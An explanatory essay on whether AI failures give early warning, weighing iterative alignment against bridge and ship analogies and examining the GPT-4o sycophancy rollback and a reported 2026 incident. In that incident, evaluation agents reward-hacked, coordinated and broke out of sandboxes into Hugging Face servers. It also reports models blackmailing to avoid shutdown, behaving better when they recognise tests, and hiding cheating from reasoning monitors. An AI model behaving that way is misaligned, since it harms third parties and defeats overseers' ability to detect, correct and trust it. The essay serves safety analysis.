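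Exponential growth in harm would guarantee warnings, but not enough time to act on them. Suppose the worst AI incident this year does $1 million of damage, and each year's worst is ten times as bad as the last. The damage reaches $10 trillion in seven years. If institutions need three years to respond to a warning, the worst incident is a thousand times as bad by the time they act. If the tenfold increases come every two months instead, the damage reaches $10 trillion in 14 months, before institutions can respond to even the first warning.

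Barak himself is pessimistic about institutions. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a post on his blog Windows on Theory, he wrote that more capable models were also better aligned, meaning they behaved more as their developers intended. But he thought alignment was improving too slowly for the rising stakes, and he saw no sign of governments getting ready. He thought the best news was that models did little scheming, or covert pursuit of their own goals, so developers could use some models to monitor others. He warned that if models began to scheme, even measuring their alignment would be hard.

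### Audit, rewind, retrain

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* turns the argument into a procedure. The name comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. It has seven steps:

1. Developers start with a pretrained model, which has learned general patterns from a large amount of data.
2. They fine-tune it, or train it further, to be helpful, honest and harmless.
3. At several points they audit it with many methods at once. They might examine the network's internal activity or put the model in situations designed to bring out bad behaviour.
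4. If they find a warning sign, they look for its approximate cause, for example in the training data or in a task that rewards cheating.
5. They rewind to a version from before the fault, change the training and try again.
6. They repeat this until the audits find nothing. If the same failure keeps returning, they change plans.
7. They release the model gradually and keep monitoring it. A serious new sign sends them back to step 4.

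The procedure doesn't require a theory that predicts which training will work. It depends on two guesses: that the loop will end after a fairly small number of rounds, and that a model that passes is very likely to be aligned. Anthropic doesn't consider any single audit reliable, but expects that half a dozen good ones would catch any dangerous misalignment in an early AGI.

That expectation depends on the audits having different weaknesses. Suppose each of six audits misses 30 per cent of misaligned models. If the misses are independent, only about one misaligned model in 1,400 passes all six. But if 5 per cent of misaligned models can recognise an audit and behave well during it, at least one in 20 gets through, however many similar audits the developers add. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether safety techniques fail independently or together,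 because developers increasingly rely on layers of them.

How much a pass means also depends on how hard alignment is. Let a be the chance that one round of training produces an aligned model, and m the chance that a misaligned model passes the audits. If aligned models always pass, the share of passing models that are misaligned is

(1 − a)m / (a + (1 − a)m)

With m at 1 per cent, this share is about 1 per cent if half of all rounds succeed, but 50 per cent if only one round in a hundred does. The number of failed rounds helps indicate which case applies. Ten failures in a row would happen less than once in a thousand times if alignment were easy enough for half of all rounds to succeed, but about 82 per cent of the time if only one in a hundred did. Developers should therefore trust a pass less after many failures.

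Repeated rounds can also weaken the audits. Each time developers reject one model and keep another, they favour whatever passes their tests, which could be good behaviour or skill at evading detection. Anthropic thinks developers could run the loop thousands of times with excellent, varied audits, but that a handful of rounds might be too many with only two or three audits. It wants researchers to build deliberately misaligned models and try to get them past the audits. Success would show that the audits are inadequate, but failure would be only weak evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

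The proposal covers AI of roughly human ability. Anthropic expects the proposal's assumptions to start failing for much stronger systems, and hopes that earlier systems will have automated much of the safety research by then. Barak is less hopeful about handing the problem to AI. He expects AI to help with many rounds of experiments, but not to be a "magic bullet", and he points out that developers will be using AI for riskier work in the meantime.

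### Failures that kill the observer

Yudkowsky replied to Barak that gradual progress doesn't solve the central problem. At some point people move from failures they can observe and learn from to a situation in which "failure kills the observer". Safety methods developed before that point have to keep working after it.

Barak answered that developers learn from a long series of problems and apply the lessons to the next, slightly harder one, so they never have to make one large leap. His critics replied that however small the steps are, an AI's incentives change once it could confidently take control. It then has a reason to try, while a weaker AI with the same aims has a reason to behave well and wait. Barak thinks a model would wait only if it cared only about taking over and was content to let a later model do it.

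A participant in the discussion of Barak's review described a case in which waiting would defeat the optimist's plan. Suppose AIs can reliably hide their aims above some capability level X, can take over only at a much higher level Y, and are willing to cooperate with one another. Researchers could then study scheming only in AIs below X, which hide it badly, but the remedies would have to work on AIs all the way up to Y. The participant still thought researchers would probably find fairly similar cases to study in advance, though perhaps in a great hurry.

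Barak also asked what evidence from current AI would change his critics' minds. One critic suggested that developers should first nearly eliminate failures on tasks within their models' abilities, so that models almost never lied in their reasoning or deleted a user's code. This would be a fair test, because developers expect to control these problems.

Yudkowsky illustrates his objection with a hypothetical in which 24 things change once AI can kill its observers. Twelve have given earlier signs, researchers have imagined and tested for another six, and the remaining six take everybody by surprise. A third of the researchers' solutions fail.

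Whether that is fatal depends on how many of the solutions have to work. Suppose there are six, and each independently has a two-thirds chance of surviving the surprises. If people need all six, the chance of safety is (2/3)⁶, or about 9 per cent. The Silver Bridge was in this position, and it fell when one bar broke. If any one solution is enough, because a single alarm leads operators to shut the AI down, the chance is 1 − (1/3)⁶, or about 99.9 per cent. Critics of Yudkowsky's example have this second case in mind.

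Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, accepts that people can't assume an AI will behave well with power just because it behaved well without it. But he thinks anyone who concludes from this that safety methods will fail needs to name what changes and why it matters. His main worry is an AI that works against its overseers, because they may miss the problem in exactly the cases where the AI can win. He therefore wants researchers to become confident that an AI isn't an adversary before it could win.

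Researchers at AI companies also accept that the most important evidence is missing. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Jan Leike, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, as saying the field was still working "on easy mode" because its models weren't really superhuman yet. That may already be changing in some areas, since an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős in 2026. A review in Lawfare lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open, including what happens before the first superhuman AI.

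### Faults that iteration hides or misses

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that if developers can see the problems and keep trying to fix them, people will probably survive anyway. He therefore wants researchers to concentrate on cases where this trial and error fails. A sudden jump in capability or a deceptive AI would make it fail, but so would more ordinary problems.

People may reward an AI for hiding its faults. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard, so they stop the software from reporting errors. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard training method, has the same effect. People rate an AI's answers, and the AI learns to give answers they rate highly, including wrong ones whose mistakes they overlook.

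People may also fail to ask the right question. An AI might design a cheap fusion generator that works perfectly, without anyone asking whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Some faults appear only after decades of wide use, as with leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but slowly poisoned people. In other cases people cannot measure what they want. Trial and error won't show a voter whether an AI's advice led to the society the voter hoped for.

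Critics replied that Wentworth treats a matter of degree as all or nothing. RLHF fixes some problems and hides others, and the fixes might be enough to change the outcome. He answered that companies already correct the faults their customers notice, so extra safety research on visible faults would rarely change the outcome. Another reply was that companies and governments often hide problems, yet the worst organizations collapse and their members move on. That has worked because the damage usually didn't reach everyone else, and whether damage from AI failures would be limited in the same way is in dispute. Time for iteration is also limited, so a method that needs 50 attempts won't help if there is time for only ten.

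*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) develops a similar objection. A corrigible AI is one that lets people correct it. Some researchers hope that an almost corrigible AI would help its developers make it fully corrigible, so they would only need to get close. The essay predicts that iteration will quickly remove the faults developers can detect, leaving them nothing more to fix by this method while the main faults remain.

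Its example is a new kind of cargo ship that engineers can test only on a lake, although it must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests reveal leaks and poor handling, which are easy to fix, but not how rusted bolts will hold under storm loads, so the engineers have to calculate how the ocean differs from the lake and strengthen the ship accordingly. The lake test corresponds to testing an AI system while it has little control over its situation, and the storm corresponds to using the same system after it has run ten large research projects, thought about its own aims and helped to redesign itself. Developers have no good theory of how the system's later situation differs from the one they test. They can train away a fault without knowing whether they have removed its cause or only taught the system to pass the test.

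One reply to the essay is that every fault found improves the odds. The writer accepts this but expects the gains to level off quickly. Another is that developers could approach dangerous conditions gradually and fix problems on the way, but a system as capable as a human researcher may know when they are testing it. Developers could also read its written reasoning, but an unwanted aim may not appear there until circumstances bring it out. A reader suggested that the AI might notice its own aims shifting and report this before the shift was complete. The writer agreed that this could sometimes happen, but expected most shifts to be too fast.

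The ship example is a convincing argument against treating a clean test record as proof of safety. It gives weaker support to the essay's conclusion that this approach is almost certain to fail. The essay bases that estimate on imagined ways a hypothetical AI could pass every test and still go wrong, and it acknowledges that imagining such failures can exaggerate the risk.

### What a warning shot has to do

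Even if weak systems fail first, somebody has to respond. Some advocates of a halt to AI development described a useful warning shot as timely, visceral, sudden and unexpected. They also said that people must be able to tell that AI was responsible, turn against further development rather than demand more of it, and have a workable policy ready.

Earlier cyberattacks, which didn't involve capable AI, show why a warning shot has to be visceral. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which then shut its pipeline. The attack caused no physical damage, but the White House soon got involved because of the queues for petrol.

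Other disasters would meet some of the conditions and miss others. Everybody would notice a pandemic that began with AI's help, but investigators might never establish that AI was involved, just as they still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. Governments would also want more AI to develop treatments. Armed robots are frightening, but they have arrived gradually enough for people to get used to them, much as NASA got used to damaged seals.

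These criteria come from people who want AI development to stop, so a warning that leads only to better defences counts as wasted. An optimist would call the warning a success if developers found the fault, repaired it and continued safely. The two sides could therefore look at the same incident and response and disagree about whether the warning worked.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt in *If Anyone Builds It* that the warning signs will ever be clear. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, so early failures may look trivial. If a weak AI did cause a disaster, companies might argue that a more capable AI is needed to prevent another. They point out that even COVID-19 did not persuade governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous.

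Other writers think that warning shots have become more likely than early AI safety researchers assumed. Those researchers often imagined a single AI that would stay quiet until it was sure of winning. Companies now replace their models often, so a model with unwanted aims might act too soon because it expects its successor to have different aims. AI abilities are also uneven, so a model that is very good at hacking might misjudge another part of its plan and fail in public. Slower progress would leave more time for such attempts. But a model that expects its successors to share its aims could still wait. These writers also expect many warning shots to be ambiguous, so they propose deciding on responses in advance, which would also have helped at Quebec.

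### The premises tested on the bridges

A small increase in an AI system's capability may produce a large change in its behaviour. Arup's engineers added walkers to the north span of the Millennium Bridge gradually, and the deck hardly responded until 166 people were walking. Steady progress in AI is therefore weak evidence that its failures will begin gradually. It does give people a chance to pause between steps, which is how the engineers could stop that test in time.

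The two bridges differ in whether early failures revealed the later danger. In London, the sway people first noticed was the dangerous motion. At Tacoma, people first noticed the deck bouncing, but it was twisting that destroyed the bridge. Nobody knows whether an AI that cheats on coding tasks or lies to users does so for the same reasons that would lead a stronger one to seize control. If it does, correcting the cheating and lying is like damping the sway in London. Otherwise, developers may be repeating the work on the jacks and cables at Tacoma, and a better-behaved AI could falsely reassure them. But Farquharson's model twisted before the Tacoma bridge did, which supports Anthropic's plan to search for dangerous behaviour rather than wait for it.

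The Millennium Bridge is the optimist's best example of a survivable warning, because the sway limited itself and people could take the load away. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also stop it, as OpenAI did in 2026, but stopping a model becomes harder as other people come to depend on AI. Barak accepts that once AI systems run much of the world's infrastructure, they could cause damage on the scale of extinction if they all turned malicious at once. There is also no obvious reason why an AI's pursuit of an unwanted aim would limit itself. An AI that gained money or computing power would probably become harder to stop, so the better comparison may be Tacoma Narrows, where the wind kept driving the deck as it twisted.

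Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies with OceanGate on the question of finding and removing the cause. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that measurements are useless without a theory of which readings mean danger. This is too strong in one respect, since OceanGate could have cancelled its Titan submersible's next dive without a theory of carbon fibre. The Millennium Bridge repair also counts against the claim, because it worked without a settled explanation of the walkers' behaviour.

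The Millennium Bridge's engineers could check their repair by having 2,000 people walk across it. AI developers have no safe equivalent, because a full test would give a powerful AI a real chance to take control. They have to rely on theory to predict what the AI would do with that chance, just as shipbuilders who can test only on a lake have to rely on theory to predict how a ship will handle the ocean.

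The bridges can't help with one part of the dispute, because a bridge cannot work out what its inspectors are looking for and adjust its behavior, as an AI might. In Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Holden Karnofsky compares testing an AI with testing the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean because he hid his doping so well. He also compares it with King Lear's problem of judging how his daughters would use power before he gave it to them.

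AI developers have some advantages that bridge engineers lack. They can copy a system, run it through the same situation thousands of times, return to an earlier version and examine the network directly. Karnofsky thought that if transformative AI was less than a decade away, there was about an even chance that researchers would learn in time to detect deception or strange aims from a network's internal workings. He added that this check, like Anthropic's audits, could become less reliable if developers kept using it to select models.

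## What AI failures so far show about warning, repair and withdrawal

OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two failures of its systems. In April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people, and it withdrew the update within days. In July 2026 models it was testing broke out of their isolated computers and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called the second incident a warning shot. OpenAI recovered from both failures, and its accounts contain enough dates and decisions to apply the five tests.

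### The flattering update

OpenAI trained GPT-4o, one of the language models behind ChatGPT, partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score its answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The model began to endorse people's doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive acts.

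Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests gave good results, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy, the field's word for this kind of flattery. OpenAI trusted the user trial over the expert testers and later called this the wrong decision.

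The user trial was a weak check because it measured nearly the same thing as the new reward signal. A model trained on user approval will do well in a trial that measures approval, even if its answers have got worse. This is a mild case of Wentworth's objection that people reward an AI for faults they overlook.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which removed much of the effect. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted five days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

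### The break-in at Hugging Face

The second failure began with ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which a model must exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the test on several models with fewer safeguards than its products have, including one model it never meant to release. The models worked as agents, meaning they took actions on a computer over many steps. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated virtual computer.

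The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except for the 27 June alert, which is reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared software service |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission; an OpenAI team notices such activity around this time |
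| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff decide not to stop the evaluation |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out the shared service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, which wipes the agents' message board; they create a new one |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
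| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the evaluation |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, then tells Hugging Face and the public |

The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They were mostly trying to cheat on the test. Many had already found the right answers but wrongly believed that the grading program also checked how they had found them. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their scores.

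### Signs before the harm

An OpenAI team saw agents passing messages and reaching the internet about six weeks before the break-in, so the incident easily passes the first test. The harm was also limited, since Hugging Face contained the attack and nobody was physically hurt. But some of the harm can't be undone, because agents copied private test data into a public dataset.

The GPT-4o update is a less clear case. Testers felt uneasy before the release, but their concerns were too vague to identify a fault, and the first clear sign came from public use. By then the model was already giving bad advice. OpenAI recognised that people were asking ChatGPT about deeply personal matters and that the fault raised concerns about mental health. The company could restore the old model, but it couldn't undo the effects of any advice users had already followed. As on the Millennium Bridge, the fault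 was a greater danger to some users than to the system itself.

Two incidents can't show how often AI faults give warning. They are well known partly because they were visible, like the bridges that people filmed, and because in both cases the developer chose to publish a long account. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. There may be other cases that no developer has noticed or reported.

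### Shortcuts, collaboration and behaviour under test

The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that the small failures of weak systems sometimes have the same causes as the large failures of strong ones, something critics of iterative correction doubt. Its main cause was reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its developers did not intend. In an older example from OpenAI, a program playing a boat-racing game collected the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course. More recent models have looked up answers on public websites.

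The company's investigators found a similar progression in the training of the model mainly responsible for the break-in. During one training run, agents increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected network settings and probed the limits of their tools. Training sometimes rewarded this. One agent, asked to recreate a program, exploited a weakness to reach the original, copied it and received a high score. Ordinary cheating on coding tasks was therefore a sign of the mechanism behind the break-in, and a developer who had eliminated the cheating might have prevented the break-in.

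Most of the trouble also came from tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved before the incident. These were 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, but they made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. The agents had learned to persist and had no accepted way to give up, a fault that developers can look for in other tests.

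The agents also worked together in ways that cheating by single agents doesn't explain. They shared discoveries, divided up the work and adopted one another's goals, and some stopped working on their own tasks. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted an approval with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part. Developers who tested each agent alone would probably have missed this behaviour, much as engineers who studied only the bounce at Tacoma Narrows would have missed the twist. Investigators did find traces of it in training, in rare cases where agents with no tools for working together still found ways to communicate.

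A test can also mislead developers if a model behaves differently when it recognises the test. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. In one version of the experiment, the researchers told the model to consider first whether it was in a test or in real use. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was in a test. The researchers grouped the runs by what the model stated, so something other than its belief may explain part of the difference.

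If belief explains most of it, a model can seem to improve without changing. Let q be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test. The measured rate of blackmail is then

6.5q + 55.1(1 − q) per cent

When a model recognises half of its tests (q is 50 per cent), developers measure a blackmail rate of 31 per cent. If a later model behaves the same way but recognises 90 per cent of its tests, they measure 11 per cent. They could mistake this for progress in alignment, although the later model would blackmail people just as often when it thought the situation was real. The same doubt applies to Barak's observation that more capable models are better aligned, because those models may also be better at recognising tests.

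Researchers therefore also try to measure how often models recognize that they are being evaluated. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* uses an automatic rater for this. If the rater sees only the model's written output, it will miss any recognition the model doesn't write down.

However, recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave well. The agents in the Hugging Face incident knew they were being evaluated and reasoned at length about how the evaluation would be graded. That reasoning made them behave worse, because they thought they had to misbehave to score higher. A model that does what it expects the grader to reward may behave well in a test of honesty and badly in a test of hacking.

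### Weeks to respond, months to double

Lead time depends on how quickly AI systems become capable enough for an existing fault to do serious harm. One measure of capability is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. A report by the evaluation group METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

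Suppose that a fault first shows itself in a system with a time horizon of H₁ and could do irreversible harm in a system with a horizon of H₂. If the trend continues, the lead time in months is

L = 3.6 log₂(H₂/H₁)

The lead time is 3.6 months if the dangerous system needs twice the horizon of the first one, 12 months if it needs ten times the horizon, and only 24 months if it needs a hundred times.

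The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, including attempts that failed. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, which would change a lead time of 12 months by little more than a month. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's stronger human testers attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

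The horizons are less certain. ErnestScribbler found that a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that affects all models equally cancels out of the ratio H₂/H₁, but it matters to a developer who has decided in advance to stop at a fixed horizon. At the current rate, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in about four months, so the developer could pass the limit about four months before noticing.

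The formula's weak point is H₂, because nobody knows what time horizon makes a given fault catastrophic. A time horizon measures how much a model can do, but the harm also depends on what people let it control. The comparison still shows how much the systems change while people respond.

| Response | Time taken | Growth in time horizon over that time, at the current rate |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of the GPT-4o update, from the start of its release | 5 days | 3% |
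| Hugging Face incident, from the first unauthorised internet access to stopping the evaluation | 54 days | 41% |
| California's law on frontier AI, from the first bill to taking effect | About 12 months | 10-fold |
| Repair of the Millennium Bridge | 20 months | 47-fold |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | About 40 months | About 2,000-fold |

The last rows are estimates based on the current rate, not measurements of how much AI improved while lawmakers were drafting. Even so, they suggest that rules written in response to one generation of AI will usually take effect when people are using a much stronger one. A law can avoid this problem only if its duties don't depend on a particular model or fault.

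The bridge repair in the table took a long time, but the delay did no harm because the bridge stayed closed and nobody was building a longer one on the same design. A developer that pauses a faulty model has as much time to study it as the engineers had in London. But other developers may continue, so the field as a whole is still using up its lead time.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident also moved quickly once one of them found usable login credentials on 10 July. Agents were running code on the company's servers on 11 July and had wide access to several groups of machines by 12 July. People had weeks to respond to the early signs but only about a day once the intrusion was under way.

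### Who decided, and when

Stopping an evaluation takes far less than six weeks, so OpenAI had enough lead time and failed the fourth test instead. The team that noticed the agents' messages in late May did not get the information to the leaders who would handle the July outage. On 27 June the on-call staff traced suspicious activity to the message board and decided the evaluation could continue. In July the security team treated the outage as a fault in a shared service, repaired it and restarted the evaluations without knowing what the messages meant.

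Each group had part of the evidence, as the engineers at Quebec did. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of the early signs should have led to an earlier response. Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI, whose models were behind it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face caught and contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified itself five days after Hugging Face's public disclosure.

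In the GPT-4o case, people with authority acted within days of seeing the fault, but they had already overruled the testers who sensed it. Restoring the old version was easy to approve because it had few drawbacks and users were complaining. Delaying a release because of a few people's impressions is harder to justify, and Brundage's objection about the burden of proof applies to that decision. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over behavioural problems such as deception, even when it can't measure them exactly and its user trials look good.

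For its internal work, the company also now requires staff to pause an activity when a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff must therefore stop if they are unsure, whereas at Quebec, the FIU bridge and the Titan, work continued while people discussed what a sign meant. The company hopes eventually to make the shutdown automatic.

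How well the rule works depends on how good the alerts are. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. They were not running on this evaluation at the time. But the company improved its monitoring using what the investigation found, concentrating on the kinds of behaviour that had occurred, so the monitors may do less well on the next incident.

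Outside scrutiny was useful but incomplete. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period covers the agents' break-in but not the decisions of late May and 27 June that allowed it. Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena and may ask about those decisions.

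Lawmakers have begun to require developers to report such incidents. The EU AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report them, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours.

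These deadlines would have made little difference in July. OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in a day after working it out, sooner than any of the three laws would have required. The delay came earlier, when staff saw signs but did not recognise them as an incident, and a reporting deadline starts only once someone has recognised one. California's law counts loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but whether this incident would fit is debatable. Warning shots are by definition small enough to survive, so a law that requires death or injury will miss many of them.

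### Repairs that hide the fault

OpenAI's first repair at Hugging Face's expense was to rebuild the shared service in early July. The security team removed exposed credentials and closed a known route to greater access. The rebuild also happened to clear the message board. By 8 July the agents had found another way to leave messages, because the repair had not changed their reasons for doing so, just as the tie-down cables at Tacoma Narrows had not removed the cause of the bridge's motion.

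Training can do something worse, which is to remove the sign and leave the fault. Modern language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for evidence of cheating. Google found that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to this written reasoning in a small training run, which was not part of any released model. The results appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures:

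| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with cheating in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with cheating | Up 26% |
| Share of cheating that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Suppose there were 100 cases of cheating at the start and the number rose to 126, in line with the suspicious features in the solutions. The model would have mentioned about 89 cases at the start and 80 at the end, so the cases it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. A developer who looked only at openly discussed cheating would have seen a fall of about 10 per cent, and one who counted suspicious words would have seen a much larger fall, even though the model was cheating more.

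A comparison run supports this explanation. When the penalty could not affect the written reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end of training as at the beginning, so training alone is unlikely to have made the model stop mentioning it in the original run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

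Google's result is a problem for the plan to correct AI by finding faults and training them away. The developers didn't intend to hide anything, and by the most obvious measure the penalty had worked. They discovered that it had failed by checking the solutions themselves, which the penalty did not directly affect. For every fault they try to remove, developers need at least one measure that the training does not directly affect. Such a measure is easier to find for cheating on code, where developers can inspect the finished program, than for a model's long-term aims.

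As part of the repairs it made after July, OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever its stronger models use tools in training or evaluation. It is also training models to stop safely when a task is impossible, distrust instructions from unauthorised agents and stay within their original task. The monitors can check whether this training works only as long as the models keep writing honestly about what they are doing. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that people familiar with the most advanced internal models say some of these models have hidden their reasoning or written a misleading cover story for it.

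After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises computer systems while working on ExploitGym. Running the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls could cut the rate of compromises more than a hundredfold. These safeguards resemble the dampers on the Millennium Bridge, but Arup's engineers could design the dampers for the densest crowd that can still walk. Nobody knows the worst case for an AI model, and a hundredfold reduction may not be enough if people run the model a thousand times as often or on much harder tasks.

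The repair of GPT-4o was simpler because OpenAI still had the earlier version. Restoring it removed all the changes at once, so the company didn't have to know which of them had caused the fault. It then began to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. Those tests should catch the same fault if it returns, but the next fault may again be one that no test covers.

### Models that cannot be closed

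A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but not one that people have downloaded. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anybody with suitable computers can copy and run them. If the developer finds a fault, it can publish a corrected version, but users may keep the old one. Roetzer made the same point about open-source models when commenting on the GPT-4o rollback for the Marketing AI Institute.

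People who download a model can also run it without its safeguards. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction came from instructions and controls around the model, so it would not protect anyone from a copy running without them. To make an open-weight model safe in this respect, developers would have to change the model itself before publishing it, in a way that later training by others could not easily undo.

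OpenAI warned in August that open-weight models would soon match the abilities of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Suppose the best open-weight model trails the best publicly available closed models by three months, slightly less than the time horizon takes to double. If a dangerous ability depends on general capability, people may then be able to download a model that has it about three months after it appears in a public closed model.

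The gap between open models and the strongest unreleased ones is presumably wider, so a company that finds a fault in an internal model has some extra time to warn others before models of that strength are generally available. This helps only if the company publishes what it learns, as OpenAI did, and the makers of open models act on it.

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to release their strongest models. They told her that many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be released safely, and that researchers have found these models difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests. Some think the problem can be solved, while others want to keep future models inside the companies or stop training new ones. Several employees said they feared that executives would put profit before safety.

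Mills's sources are anonymous, and she does not say what share of the staff agrees with them, so her report is stronger evidence of a serious dispute than of how dangerous the models are. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. It also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

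The Hugging Face incident supports Anthropic on this point, because OpenAI had never planned to release the model mainly responsible. Keeping a model internal limits the number of people who can misuse it and makes it easier to shut down. But the company's own researchers still run it, often with fewer safeguards than the public version would have. Stopping the training of new models would go further, since the agents first left one another notes during a training run, but it would still leave the strongest existing models in use inside the companies.
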